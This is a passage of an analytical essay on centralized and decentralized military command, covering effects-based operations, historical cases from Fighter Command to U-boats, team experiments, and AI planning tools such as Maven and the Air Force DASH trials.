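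Mattis's central claim was that no amount of technology or training would let anyone accurately predict how complex systems react, because enemies have free will. If he was right, this limit applies to machines as well as generals. He supported the claim with history, his own experience and disappointing exercises. None of these measured how often planners' predictions came true, so they cannot show how much predictions could improve.

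"Accurately" is also a demanding standard. A commander deciding whether to blockade Red needs to know only roughly how much a blockade would reduce the chance of mining, not exactly what Red's leader will do. Free will makes certainty impossible, but people still behave in patterns, which insurers and pollsters use to make predictions. Prediction is harder in war than in ordinary life because an enemy has strong reason to break a pattern that someone has noticed.

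### The case for keeping EBO

Air Force colonels Carpenter and Andrews answered Mattis in Joint Force Quarterly's *Focus on Land Warfare* (2009). They called effects-based operations (EBO) "combat proven" because it had guided the air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999. They thought Mattis should have separated EBO from operational net assessment (ONA) and system-of-systems analysis (SoSA) instead of banning all three. They also argued that commanders micromanage because modern communications let them and because they fear the consequences of a subordinate's mistake, not because of EBO.

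The mixed results of 1991 only partly support them. A reader commenting in Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008) objected that neither campaign had achieved much until ground forces went in. The reader also found it odd that a service that insists on controlling every aircraft in a theatre of war would praise mission orders.

In *Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), Jeffrey Hukill, a retired officer who had taught Air Force doctrine, writes that the Air Force strenuously opposed adding operational net assessment and parts of system-of-systems analysis to effects-based operations. It objected mostly in closed discussions among doctrine writers and academics, and won only some disclaimers in Joint Forces Command's handbooks. The Air Force wrote in its own doctrine that prediction could "never be a perfect science" in a world of complex systems.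 Hukill and the magazine with a similar account are both close to the Air Force, but Van Riper agreed that Joint Forces Command's version differed from the original and was the worst.

Hukill concedes that the Air Force did not explain EBO properly in its doctrine until 2004, and that joint doctrine followed only in 2006. By then, supporters had each been teaching their own version for more than ten years. Another reader quoted in Small Wars Journal called EBO a "shape shifter" because its supporters credited it with every success and explained every failure as EBO done badly. Boyd's theory is hard to disprove for the same reason.

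It helps to test some of Mattis's charges against the two versions separately.

| Charge | Air planning in 1991 | ONA and SoSA |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes too much predictability | Mostly untrue of aircraft and electricity, true of the hope that blackouts would weaken the regime | True wherever a link depended on people's choices |
| Needs too much knowledge | Partly true: planners adjusted to gaps but missed most nuclear sites | True: a full database could take a year to build |
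| Centralizes command | True: a small group in Riyadh chose the targets | True: scarce analysts and secret intelligence were at the top |
| Uses confusing terms | Little sign of it | True |

Centralization is the only criticism that clearly applies to both. Mattis treated it as a fault in itself, which is persuasive for a land battle against a scattered enemy but much less so for a day of air strikes on 152 targets.

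Tomislav Ruby, another Air Force colonel, defended EBO as a remedy for a flaw in older campaign plans. In a passage that Gregor quotes, he argued that those plans left too wide a gap between the commander's intent and the tasks of individual units. Staffs checked whether units had completed their tasks, such as clearing a list of villages, but seldom whether this was advancing the war's aims, such as weakening an insurgency.

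Gregor thinks that the critics misrepresented EBO and that it never required certainty about cause and effect. When a ceiling light goes out, the bulb may have burned out, someone may have turned off the switch, or the power station may have failed. You can't tell which by reasoning alone, so you try something and watch what happens. He thinks ONA could have given planners a store of such observations to learn from. He notes that in August 2009 the American commander in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal, asked for more troops while admitting that his headquarters still had to develop ways to measure whether its strategy was working.

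The gap McChrystal identified was real, but the critics were not entirely attacking a straw man. Joint Forces Command had claimed that system-of-systems analysis (SoSA) could force a target "to choose only options that we make available", a line that appears in Van Riper's Joint Force Quarterly article. Some people inside the project made more modest claims.

The dispute was also about money and status. If air strikes alone could win wars, the country would need fewer soldiers and marines. Army colonel Gary Cheek, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, wrote that many senior Army officers saw EBO as a way to "line Air Force coffers" at the expense of land forces. Carpenter and Andrews suspected that Mattis's real aim was to exclude the strategic use of air power. The Air Force hardly responded in public, because the defense secretary had dismissed its civilian head and its chief of staff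 the month before. Deptula, by then a general, later compared the ban to book burning.

Rivalry between the services explains the tone of the debate better than its outcome, because officers in every service had practical objections to ONA and some users outside the Air Force liked it. A former Pacific Command officer who had used the method to rewrite war plans in 2003 called its benefits tremendous in *Live on, EBO* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009).

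### Van Riper's answer

Carpenter and Andrews had accused Mattis of discarding what was valuable in effects-based operations along with what was flawed. Van Riper replied in the same issue that there had been nothing valuable to discard. He did praise Warden and Deptula for asking how to disable a whole air-defence system instead of listing targets one by one. But he thought they had only rediscovered the need to explain why a task matters, and could as easily have called their approach "intent-based" operations.

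He argued that their method worked on man-made systems whose parts depend on one another in fixed ways. The links in an economy or a tribe are looser and constantly changing, and the system may repair itself when someone cuts one. Joint Forces Command had ignored this difference. Its "effects" were often ordinary tasks put in the past tense, such as "defeated Red's attack" instead of "defeat Red's attack". He was angry that taxpayers had spent tens of millions of dollars on this.

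He used chess to argue that nobody could compute how an action would spread through a society. The game has only 64 squares and 32 pieces, yet he puts the number of possible games at 10¹²⁸, far more than the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. The comparison proves less than he intended, because a player can win by judging positions well and pruning bad moves. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. War is harder than chess because the pieces are partly hidden, the rules change during play and nobody can practise the same war a million times.

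The events of 2008 therefore support the sceptic's argument against a single directing intelligence less than people often suppose. One commander dropped a method after a scripted experiment and a long quarrel between the services, but no fair test had shown that it could not work. The advocates' position is no stronger. The victories they cite, in 1991 and 1999, both came before the command began work on ONA in 2000, and no advocate points to a campaign in which the database correctly predicted how an enemy's leaders or people would behave.

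### Effects in doctrine after 2008

The word "effects" remained in use after the ban. Carpenter and Andrews counted its appearances in the American joint manual on planning: none in the 1995 edition, three in 2002 and 124 in 2006. The February 2008 revision of the joint manual on operations explains that forces carry out tasks to create effects, effects achieve objectives, and objectives lead to the end state. Van Riper complained that both manuals also kept the command's diagram of overlapping political, military, economic and other systems, and dropped only the name SoSA.

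Joint Forces Command closed in 2011. Adams (2020), writing for the U.S. Army War College's online journal, found that joint doctrine and most of the services' own doctrines had dropped effects-based operations as a concept, but that effects remained one of the elements of operational design, the framework commanders use to shape a campaign.

The Air Force kept more of effects-based operations. Its 2013 manual on operations and planning strongly supported an "effects-based approach to operations", but it left out the software and described the approach as a way of thinking that does not prescribe any particular strategy.

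NATO had also adopted an effects-based approach, which it linked to cooperation between soldiers, diplomats and aid agencies. Carpenter and Andrews say this had stalled by 2009 because France did not want the alliance to take on tasks beyond its traditional military role. Gregor notes that British planners continued to use effects and carried the idea into NATO's planning. Deptula said in 2013 that officers from armies and air forces had supported the idea at recent NATO air-power conferences in Germany.

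## Where central command has worked

Several highly centralized military systems have worked well, including the 1991 target plan, although General Mattis counted centralization among the faults of effects-based operations. One of the best documented is the system the Royal Air Force (RAF) used to defend Britain in 1940.

### Fighter Command in 1940

Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command, had 59 squadrons in July 1940, many still recovering from the fighting in France. He could not keep enough of them in the air to guard the whole coast, so he had to send each one where a raid was coming. *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946), a despatch he submitted in 1941, explains how Fighter Command's system handled a raid.

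1. **Detection.** Radar stations about 30 miles apart picked up approaching aircraft at an average distance of 80 miles. They missed anything below 1,000 feet, so smaller stations with a range of about 30 miles watched for low-flying aircraft.
2. **Filtering.** All radar reports went to a filter room at Command headquarters, where staff removed surplus information and worked out which aircraft were British. Dowding called this their hardest and most important task. Officers from Bomber and Coastal Commands sat there with details of their own flights.
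3. **One picture.** The filter room telephoned each track to the plotting tables at Command, group and sector headquarters at the same time. Once a raid crossed the coast, only the Observer Corps could follow it, by sight and sound. Every table used the same grid. Plotters changed the colour of their counters every five minutes and removed old ones after 15, by which time a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour would have moved more than 60 miles.
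4. **Allocation.** Command decided which group should deal with a raid if there was any doubt. The group commander chose a sector and the size of the force, and the sector commander chose the squadrons.
5. **Interception.** The sector tracked its own fighters by radio signals that selected aircraft sent for 15 seconds in every minute. It could then direct them towards the raid with short orders such as "Vector 230", meaning a course of 230 degrees.
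6. **Combat.** When the pilots saw the enemy, they took over and fought as they thought best.

At 250 miles an hour, a bomber covers 80 miles in about 19 minutes. A squadron at "readiness" could take off within five minutes, which left some time to climb, but one that was "available" needed 20 minutes. A shared picture helped commanders keep only some squadrons at short notice.

Dowding thought it "quite impossible to centralise Tactical control at Command Headquarters". During heavy fighting, even group commanders were too busy to manage interceptions. His system therefore centralized information and identification, and left most decisions to the lowest headquarters that had all the relevant information.

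Dowding wanted more central control over anti-aircraft guns. Some belonged to mobile army units, and Fighter Command often did not know where they were. It could not warn their crews of raids or tell them that British fighters were nearby. It could quickly move the guns it did control to where they were needed. When the night attacks on London became serious, Dowding and Frederick Pile, who commanded the guns, roughly doubled the defences south and south-east of the city within 24 hours.

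The system worked much less well when it lacked accurate measurements. It could not guide fighters accurately enough to find unlit bombers at night or single aircraft in cloud. Radar estimates of a raid's size were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 percent, and Dowding suspected that whole formations went unrecorded on busy days. The Germans also listened to the radio orders. When they seemed to be exploiting the heights they heard, Dowding introduced a false figure, so that an order to fly at 18,000 feet meant 21,000.

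Communications held up partly because they were well protected and partly through luck. According to the section on airfield damage in the Gazette despatch, earth banks protected the sector operations rooms from everything except a direct hit, and no heavy bomb hit one directly.

Dowding was describing a system he had created. Britain also had other advantages, such as recovering pilots who came down on home ground, so the battle cannot show how much the control system contributed. But without radar and a way to use its reports, the fighters would have had to search for raids or wait for them to arrive. Some critics say Dowding controlled too little, because he did not settle a dispute over tactics between two of his groups and so left the pilots of the hardest-pressed group with an unnecessary burden.

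### The air tasking order

Fighter Command assigned squadrons within minutes, whereas an American air headquarters plans a whole day of flying about three days ahead and issues the plan as an air tasking order. *Beyond Targeting*, a study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out the official timetable.

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Result |
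|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | The air commander's priorities |
| Choose targets | 60 to 36 | One list, in order of priority |
| Match weapons and aircraft to targets | 48 to 18 | A master attack plan |
| Write and send the orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order, special instructions and airspace rules |
| Fly the missions | 0, for the next 24 hours | Attacks, patrols, refuelling and other flights |

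One cycle can include hundreds of targets. Planners first choose a weapon for each target, then an aircraft that can deliver it through the local air defences. That aircraft may also need an escort, a jamming aircraft, a tanker, a radio frequency and a call sign. Two air wings that planned separately might both count on the same tanker. Headquarters leaves the detailed planning of each mission to the unit that will fly it.

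Each order takes three days to prepare and covers one day, so at any time the staff is working on about three orders while crews fly a fourth. This makes late changes difficult. A target that just makes the day's list will be attacked 36 to 60 hours later, while one that just misses it waits another day, or 60 to 84 hours in total.

A bridge stays in place, but mobile missile launchers may not. If half of the launchers still in place move every 24 hours, about 35 percent will remain after 36 hours and about 9 percent after 84 hours.

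Air forces therefore keep a few aircraft on call for targets that appear suddenly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks repeatedly wanted to bring forward attacks on a couple of dozen known targets. There were too many for the aircraft on call, and it was too late to rewrite the next day's plan. One of the two researchers saw his frustration at first hand.

Hunting for mobile targets also disrupts other operations. In 1991 commanders diverted F-15E bombers from planned attacks to search for Iraq's Scud missile launchers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Calvin Waller, the deputy commander of the coalition forces, threatened the air planner Buster Glosson with violence if he changed another target without approval. Glosson later said the alternative was to cancel everything and wait for another day. Combat Aircraft's *facing missile threat* calls the results of the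 hunt inconclusive.

Enemies have learned from this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* reports that Serb tanks hid under trees during the 1999 air campaign when they were not fighting. The U.S. Air Force responded by trying to shorten every step from finding a target to checking the damage. Reconnaissance aircraft must also change plans, and RAND's *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* notes that the officers who redirect them may not know how important the cancelled task was.

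Central planning does not have to take 72 hours. That timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and in recent practice planners did much of their target selection in spreadsheets and slides. Different headquarters often edited separate copies, so a planner might not know that a colleague had moved a target to the no-strike list. Better software could remove some of this delay, though crews would still need time to prepare.

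Another remedy is to delegate more. Robin Kimmelman and Tom Cantrell, writing in ASOR, an American air-power journal, want air forces to routinely use mission-type orders alongside the air tasking order, not only when communications fail.

### The Soviet offensive of June 1944

Operation Bagration, the Red Army's offensive in Belorussia, was a much larger case of central planning. The Stavka, the Soviet supreme headquarters under Stalin, and the General Staff in Moscow set objectives for four fronts, each a group of several armies. The four fronts together had well over a million soldiers.

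Moscow also did things that no front commander could have done alone. It secretly moved a tank army from the south to Belorussia, while a deception plan encouraged the Germans to expect the main attack in Ukraine. Marshals Georgy Zhukov and Aleksandr Vasilevsky went forward as the Stavka's representatives, and each coordinated two of the fronts. Like Moltke's staff officers, they gave the centre information that did not depend on routine reports.

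The attack began in late June. Soviet troops took Minsk on 3 July and had advanced several hundred kilometres by the end of August, destroying most of the German Army Group Centre.

Local commanders influenced the plan. Konstantin Rokossovsky, who commanded one of the fronts, wanted two main thrusts in his sector instead of one. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin twice sent him out of the room to reconsider, then agreed. Rokossovsky may have embellished the story, but his front did attack in two places.

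The offensive is good evidence that one headquarters can plan an enormous operation, but weaker evidence that central planning beats the alternatives. The Soviets had far more men, tanks and aircraft, and still suffered about 770,000 casualties by their own later count. Hitler also controlled his forces tightly, ordering garrisons to hold "fortified places" and refusing to let armies withdraw until it was too late. Unlike Hitler's headquarters, Stalin's had large reserves and a fairly accurate idea of the enemy's position.

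### U-boats directed by radio

Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War, had good reasons to direct them from shore. A submarine's crew could see only a few miles of ocean, and a single boat could rarely do much damage to a well-escorted convoy. His staff therefore spread boats in a line across a convoy's likely route. The first crew to sight the convoy reported its position and followed it, and headquarters ordered other boats to join the pursuit. Each captain then chose how to attack.

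This resembles Fighter Command's division of work, but most of Fighter Command's reports travelled by telephone, while the U-boats had to use radio, which the Allies could hear. When two receiving stations measured the direction of a signal, the boat was roughly where the two lines crossed. Escort ships later carried similar equipment and could drive off a boat that was reporting a convoy.

British codebreakers also regularly read German naval messages from mid-1941. They lost access to the Atlantic U-boats' messages in February 1942, when the Germans added a fourth rotor to their Enigma cipher machines, and did not regain it until December. Because headquarters positioned whole groups of boats by radio, one deciphered order could show where a patrol line would be, and the British Admiralty could send a convoy around it.

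In May 1943 the Germans lost about 40 U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic. Allied codebreaking was part of the reason, along with more escorts, better radar and aircraft that could reach the middle of the ocean. Dönitz's central control had likewise benefited from German codebreakers, who had read a British convoy cipher for long periods.

Boats operating alone on general instructions would have sent fewer signals, but they would also have found fewer convoys and attacked in smaller numbers. Radio control was probably a sensible choice as long as the messages stayed secret. When they did not, the enemy could also learn where all the boats were.

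### Small groups in the laboratory

Historical cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of central control, so researchers have tried to compare centralized and decentralized teams on the same task. In 1951 the psychologist Harold Leavitt published an experiment with 100 students in groups of five. Each student held a card with several symbols, and the group had to pass written notes to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards.

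Leavitt varied who could write to whom. In a star (he called it a wheel), four people could write only to a fifth in the middle. In a ring, each could write to two neighbours. He also tested a chain and a Y shape. Groups in the star soon settled on sending everything to the person in the middle, and at their best they were faster than groups in the ring. People in the ring sent more messages and made more mistakes, but enjoyed the work more than people at the edges of the star.

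One person who has all the cards can very easily find the symbol that appears on all of them. Marvin Shaw reviewed later experiments of this kind in 1964 and found that decentralized networks tended to do better on complex problems, where the person in the middle could become overloaded.

### The ELICIT trials

ELICIT, a computer game, is a harder version of the same kind of task. Seventeen players act as intelligence analysts and try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. Each player receives four of the game's 68 clues over ten minutes, and no one can solve the problem alone. Players cannot talk, but they can send clues to one another or post them on four shared screens, one for each question.

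In the hierarchical version, a leader supervises four teams. Each team can use only the screen for its own question, and only the leader can use all four. The decentralized version has no leader, and everyone can use every screen. It is modeled on the "edge" organization, David Alberts and Richard Hayes's term for one that gives information and authority to the people at its edges.

Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. Of the four groups, one always played as an edge team, one always as a hierarchy, and two switched halfway through, in opposite orders. The researchers scored speed and accuracy from 0 to 1. Edge players averaged 0.47 for speed against 0.33 for the hierarchy, a difference of about nine minutes in games that could last an hour. For accuracy,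 edge players averaged 0.69 and the hierarchy 0.66, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The speed difference came from the two groups that switched. Their players could also send one another cards with their current theories about the attack, but in the hierarchy they could send them only to immediate superiors and subordinates. With these cards, the hierarchy was about 14 minutes slower than the edge teams. In the other two groups, which exchanged only clues, the hierarchy and the edge teams were almost equal in speed and accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because one group consisted mainly of doctoral students in information science and the other of students with backgrounds in special operations or intelligence.

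The effect of switching also depended on its direction. The group that changed from hierarchy to edge was about 14 minutes faster in its next game, while the group that changed from edge to hierarchy was about 22 minutes slower and less accurate at first, then recovered its accuracy. Armies that loosen control in a pursuit and tighten it for a river crossing may find the tightening harder.

The hierarchy in these trials also hid most of the information from most of its members, so the experiment tested restricted information at least as much as central decision-making. *Reconciling Hierarchical and Edge Organizations* (Grant and de Waard, 2014) similarly distinguishes an organization's formal structure from the paths its information takes. On 11 September 2001, for example, an American air traffic controller telephoned the military directly about a hijacked aircraft, although the two organizations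 had separate chains of command.

Thunholm and colleagues (2009) ran an ELICIT experiment that added a hybrid form with some central coordination. Hybrid and hierarchical teams were equally accurate and understood the situation equally well, but the hybrid teams decided faster.

Powley and Nissen (2009), in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, tested whether the relative performance of hierarchies and decentralized "edge" teams depends on trust. They divided 136 graduate students into teams of 17. Some teams read that their colleagues were able and shared information freely, while others read that people often withheld information and that they should beware of "moles and free-riders". Among players told to trust each other, edge teams were faster and more accurate. Among those told to be suspicious, hierarchies were faster and about as accurate. Only two teams played under each combination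 of structure and instructions, and a page of text is a weak substitute for real distrust. The result still suggests that mission command loses some of its advantage when subordinates do not trust one another.

It is also unclear how different the teams were. In *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, Stanton, Walker and Sorensen used the game's records from seven sets of trials in several countries to reconstruct who had communicated with whom. Both kinds of team had behaved much like Leavitt's star, mostly channelling information through a centre. In five of the seven sets, the edge teams, which were left to organize themselves, were even more star-like than the hierarchies.

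Stanton and colleagues think this was the right choice for the task because the answer was fixed and players only had to assemble scattered facts. ELICIT is a reasonable test of intelligence analysis but a poor test of command in battle, because no enemy reacts to the team's guesses and nobody has to move troops.

### A simulated force of 40,000 people

In *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Orr and Nissen (2006) compared a three-level hierarchy with a one-level edge organization. They used a computer model at the Naval Postgraduate School because researchers cannot reorganize a real army twice to compare the results. Simulated workers in the model complete tasks, make mistakes, exchange messages and sometimes wait for a superior to decide. Orr and Nissen ran both organizations on a mission of moderate difficulty and on a harder one with more complexity, uncertainty and errors.

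| Measure | Edge, moderate | Hierarchy, moderate | Edge, harder | Hierarchy, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (days) | 223 | 229 | 234 | 313 |
| Cost ($ million) | 894 | 1,165 | 970 | 1,621 |
| Redoing work (thousand person-days) | 113 | 135 | 166 | 429 |
| Coordination (thousand person-days) | 186 | 15 | 227 | 39 |
| Waiting for decisions (thousand person-days) | 0 | 62 | 0 | 189 |
| Risk index | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

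On the moderate mission the two forms took almost the same time. On the harder one the hierarchy took much longer, largely because mistakes produced more questions for superiors. Slides from an earlier run, in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Nissen, 2005), show that the commander had the hierarchy's longest backlog, 24 days on the moderate mission and 27 on the harder one.

In both settings, the edge organization scored about twice as high on the risk index, which measures the share of work on mistakes that people ignored or only patched. Edge workers never waited for a decision, but they left more faults in the finished work. A force that can correct its errors later may accept those faults, but one about to send a thousand vehicles over a single bridge may prefer to wait for a decision.

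When the researchers gave both organizations better networks and more skilled and experienced people, the hierarchy finished the harder mission in 224 days, slightly faster than it had finished the moderate one without these improvements. The edge organization took 159 days.

Orr and Nissen chose the settings that defined each organization. For example, they made edge workers much more likely to share information and gave them no superiors to wait for, so the absence of waiting was as much an assumption as a finding. The model also treats war as a large project, with no enemy trying to stop it. It is useful for showing how delays can accumulate at the top, but its exact numbers are of little use for judging any real force.

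### When the centre has the advantage

A simple example combines the conditions that favour central direction. Suppose eight fighter squadrons defend four sectors. The enemy always attacks two sectors at once, and stopping each attack takes four squadrons. If every sector keeps two squadrons, each attack meets only two, while the other four sit idle. A headquarters that can move all eight could send four against each attack.

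The advantage depends first on squadrons being scarce. With 16 squadrons, every sector could have four of its own, and headquarters would add nothing by moving them. The squadrons must also be able to reach another sector in time and fight well when they get there. Sharing units also creates problems. Grant and de Waard found that when the Dutch army assembled task forces from many small units, the units did not know one another, needed extra training and depended on a larger staff to coordinate them.

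Headquarters must also be able to locate attacks accurately. If it locates each one correctly 90 percent of the time, an average of 3.6 squadrons meets each attack. If it is right only half the time, the average falls to two, no better than leaving the squadrons where they were. Radar could locate a daylight raid accurately enough for headquarters to direct squadrons to it. Dell and Querubin's study of bombing in Vietnam suggests that precise measurement does not help when it measures the wrong thing.

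For central command to work, the centre must also act faster than the problem changes. Suppose headquarters starts with 90 percent of locations correct, but half of those still correct go out of date every ten minutes. After about eight and a half minutes, its accuracy falls to 50 percent and the advantage disappears. Headquarters may be able to take three days to arrange the bombing of a bridge, but even ten minutes may be too long when it has to meet a raid.

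Finally, central command depends on its orders arriving. If squadrons stay on the ground whenever the link fails, a headquarters that is right 90 percent of the time needs the link to work more than about 56 percent of the time to do better than local control. If squadrons instead have standing instructions to defend their own sector when they hear nothing, and the link works half the time, each attack meets an average of 3.6 squadrons when the link works and two when it fails, or 2.8 overall. Central allocation with this local fallback is better than local control alone as long as headquarters is right more than half the time and the enemy can block its messages but not falsify them.

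## AI in military headquarters and the idea of a single machine strategist

Central direction works best when a headquarters has accurate information and can act on it before it goes out of date. AI can speed up the planning between receiving information and acting on it, and the United States relied on it in a large war in 2026. Experiments since 2025 have also compared machines with human planners, but their published results provide little evidence of how a machine would perform against an enemy who fights back.

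### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the American software company Palantir, helped them do this. By comparison, the 1991 air plan against Iraq listed 152 targets for its first day. After a month, the total in Iran had reached 13,000.

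At a Palantir conference in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's work. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the software combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to strike each target, then generated courses of action for that unit, including the direction of attack and the munitions. An air headquarters using the traditional timetable takes a day or more to match units to targets in this way. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says Maven condenses hours or days of such work into minutes.

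People still had to approve the results. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If each target needs half an hour of checking, one day's list takes 500 hours, or about 42 people on twelve-hour shifts. Planners may have checked many of the first day's targets before the war, but not those that appeared later. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks operators have far too little time to review what the system gives them.

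The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. According to John Warden's theory, this should have helped paralyse the rest of the country's system. Nine months later, Khamenei's son led the country, and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. In July, the American commander reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. As in 1991, the attackers achieved most of the planned physical effects but not the political result they wanted.

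This is poor evidence about whether a machine could plan a war's strategy, because people chose the strategy and used Maven to help carry it out. Feldstein argues that American leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with progress towards victory.

### The school in Minab

One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to the American broadcaster KEYT.

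American intelligence had recorded the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the record. Semafor found that public information showed a school there and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who saw only the old file would have had little reason to doubt it. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

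Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says an unreleased Pentagon review also criticized cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Soon after the strike, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

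The official inquiry has not settled the matter. In April, investigators sent their findings to Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region. An official told KEYT that the military then delayed to investigate further because the failures went back years. In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

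The accounts that blame people and those that blame AI are partly compatible. If the record was wrong before Maven used it, the original mistake was human. But a faster system gives people less time to catch such mistakes and multiplies their number. If 99.5 percent of target records are correct, a day with 152 targets includes, on average, fewer than one wrong target, a day with 1,000 includes five, and a campaign with 13,000 includes 65. For the 1,000-target day to include no more wrong targets than the 152-target day, more than 99.9 percent of the records would have to be correct.

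Anybody living in Minab could have told the Americans about the school. This partly supports the sceptic's argument that people on the spot know things headquarters does not, but the American military also had the information and failed to use it. More AI might have helped. Some targeting experts quoted by The Decoder want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. A machine can do that for 1,000 targets a day more easily than a staff can.

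### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has published the most detailed comparison of human and machine planners. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, gives software teams about two weeks to build tools for one part of a headquarters' work, then compares crews who use the tools with crews who do not.

A photograph caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* dates the latest round to July 2026, but the Air Force gave no figures for it. A larger experiment called MASH, which tested several tools, took place in May. ExecutiveGov quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, as seeing a "significant acceleration in decision-making speed", though his team was still analysing the data. The published figures therefore come from 2025, and the tools behind them are more than a year old.

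| Round | Task | People alone | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a sequence of actions for an air, space, cyber or naval problem | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose aircraft and weapons for targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; accuracy similar to people's |

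The DASH 3 figures come from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account. The problems included protecting a disabled ship and moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that the organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages to read beforehand, and many forgot or misremembered what they had read.

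The best tool also had help from its developers, who had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing documents in a form the software could use. A real headquarters would have to do this continually, with reports that are late or contradict one another. Still, the contest did not clearly favour the machines, because the problems were new to them too, and real staffs also have to work on unfamiliar problems under pressure.

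The share of workable plans exaggerates the gap in one respect. If a staff writes three plans and each independently has a 48 percent chance of being workable, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one is. A commander who can tell good plans from bad ones would therefore usually have one to use. The machine would be much more useful to a commander who cannot tell them apart and would choose a bad plan about half the time.

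The errors in DASH 2 were harder to see. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gives the example of a plan that assigns a heat-seeking weapon to a target under cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the machines produced plans about 400 times as fast as people did, but quotes Claude as saying that not all of the plans would work. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent.

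Henley adds that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. Either the officer looks at only the few solutions the software ranks highest, or a second program does most of the checking. In both cases, software makes part of the decision, even if a person formally approves it.

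The Air Force makes an executable plan in 13 steps, and DASH 3 tested only one of them. If all 13 took the same time, doing one instantly would save less than 8 percent of the total time, though similar tools could speed up the others.

The accounts of DASH 2 and DASH 3 do not mention an opposing player who could discover a plan and respond to it. Organizers even added the weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A plan therefore counted as "workable" if it looked sound to the evaluators, even though it had not beaten an opponent. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes the newest experiments as drawing on game theory and going beyond "simple, reactive scenarios".

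### When a staff trusts the machine too much

A machine's plan usually passes through a staff before it reaches the commander, and a poor suggestion can affect how the staff thinks. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, a planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July a team planning a Pacific campaign asked the AI system Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The resulting plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the problem about half an hour into the game, but one defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly lost them the game. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, and to a habit of trusting automated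 advice over one's own judgment.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, students drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They overlooked Taiwan, and the machine's output also omitted it, because neither the scenario nor their papers mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems can only extend patterns in past data and cannot reason, as commanders must, about situations without precedent.

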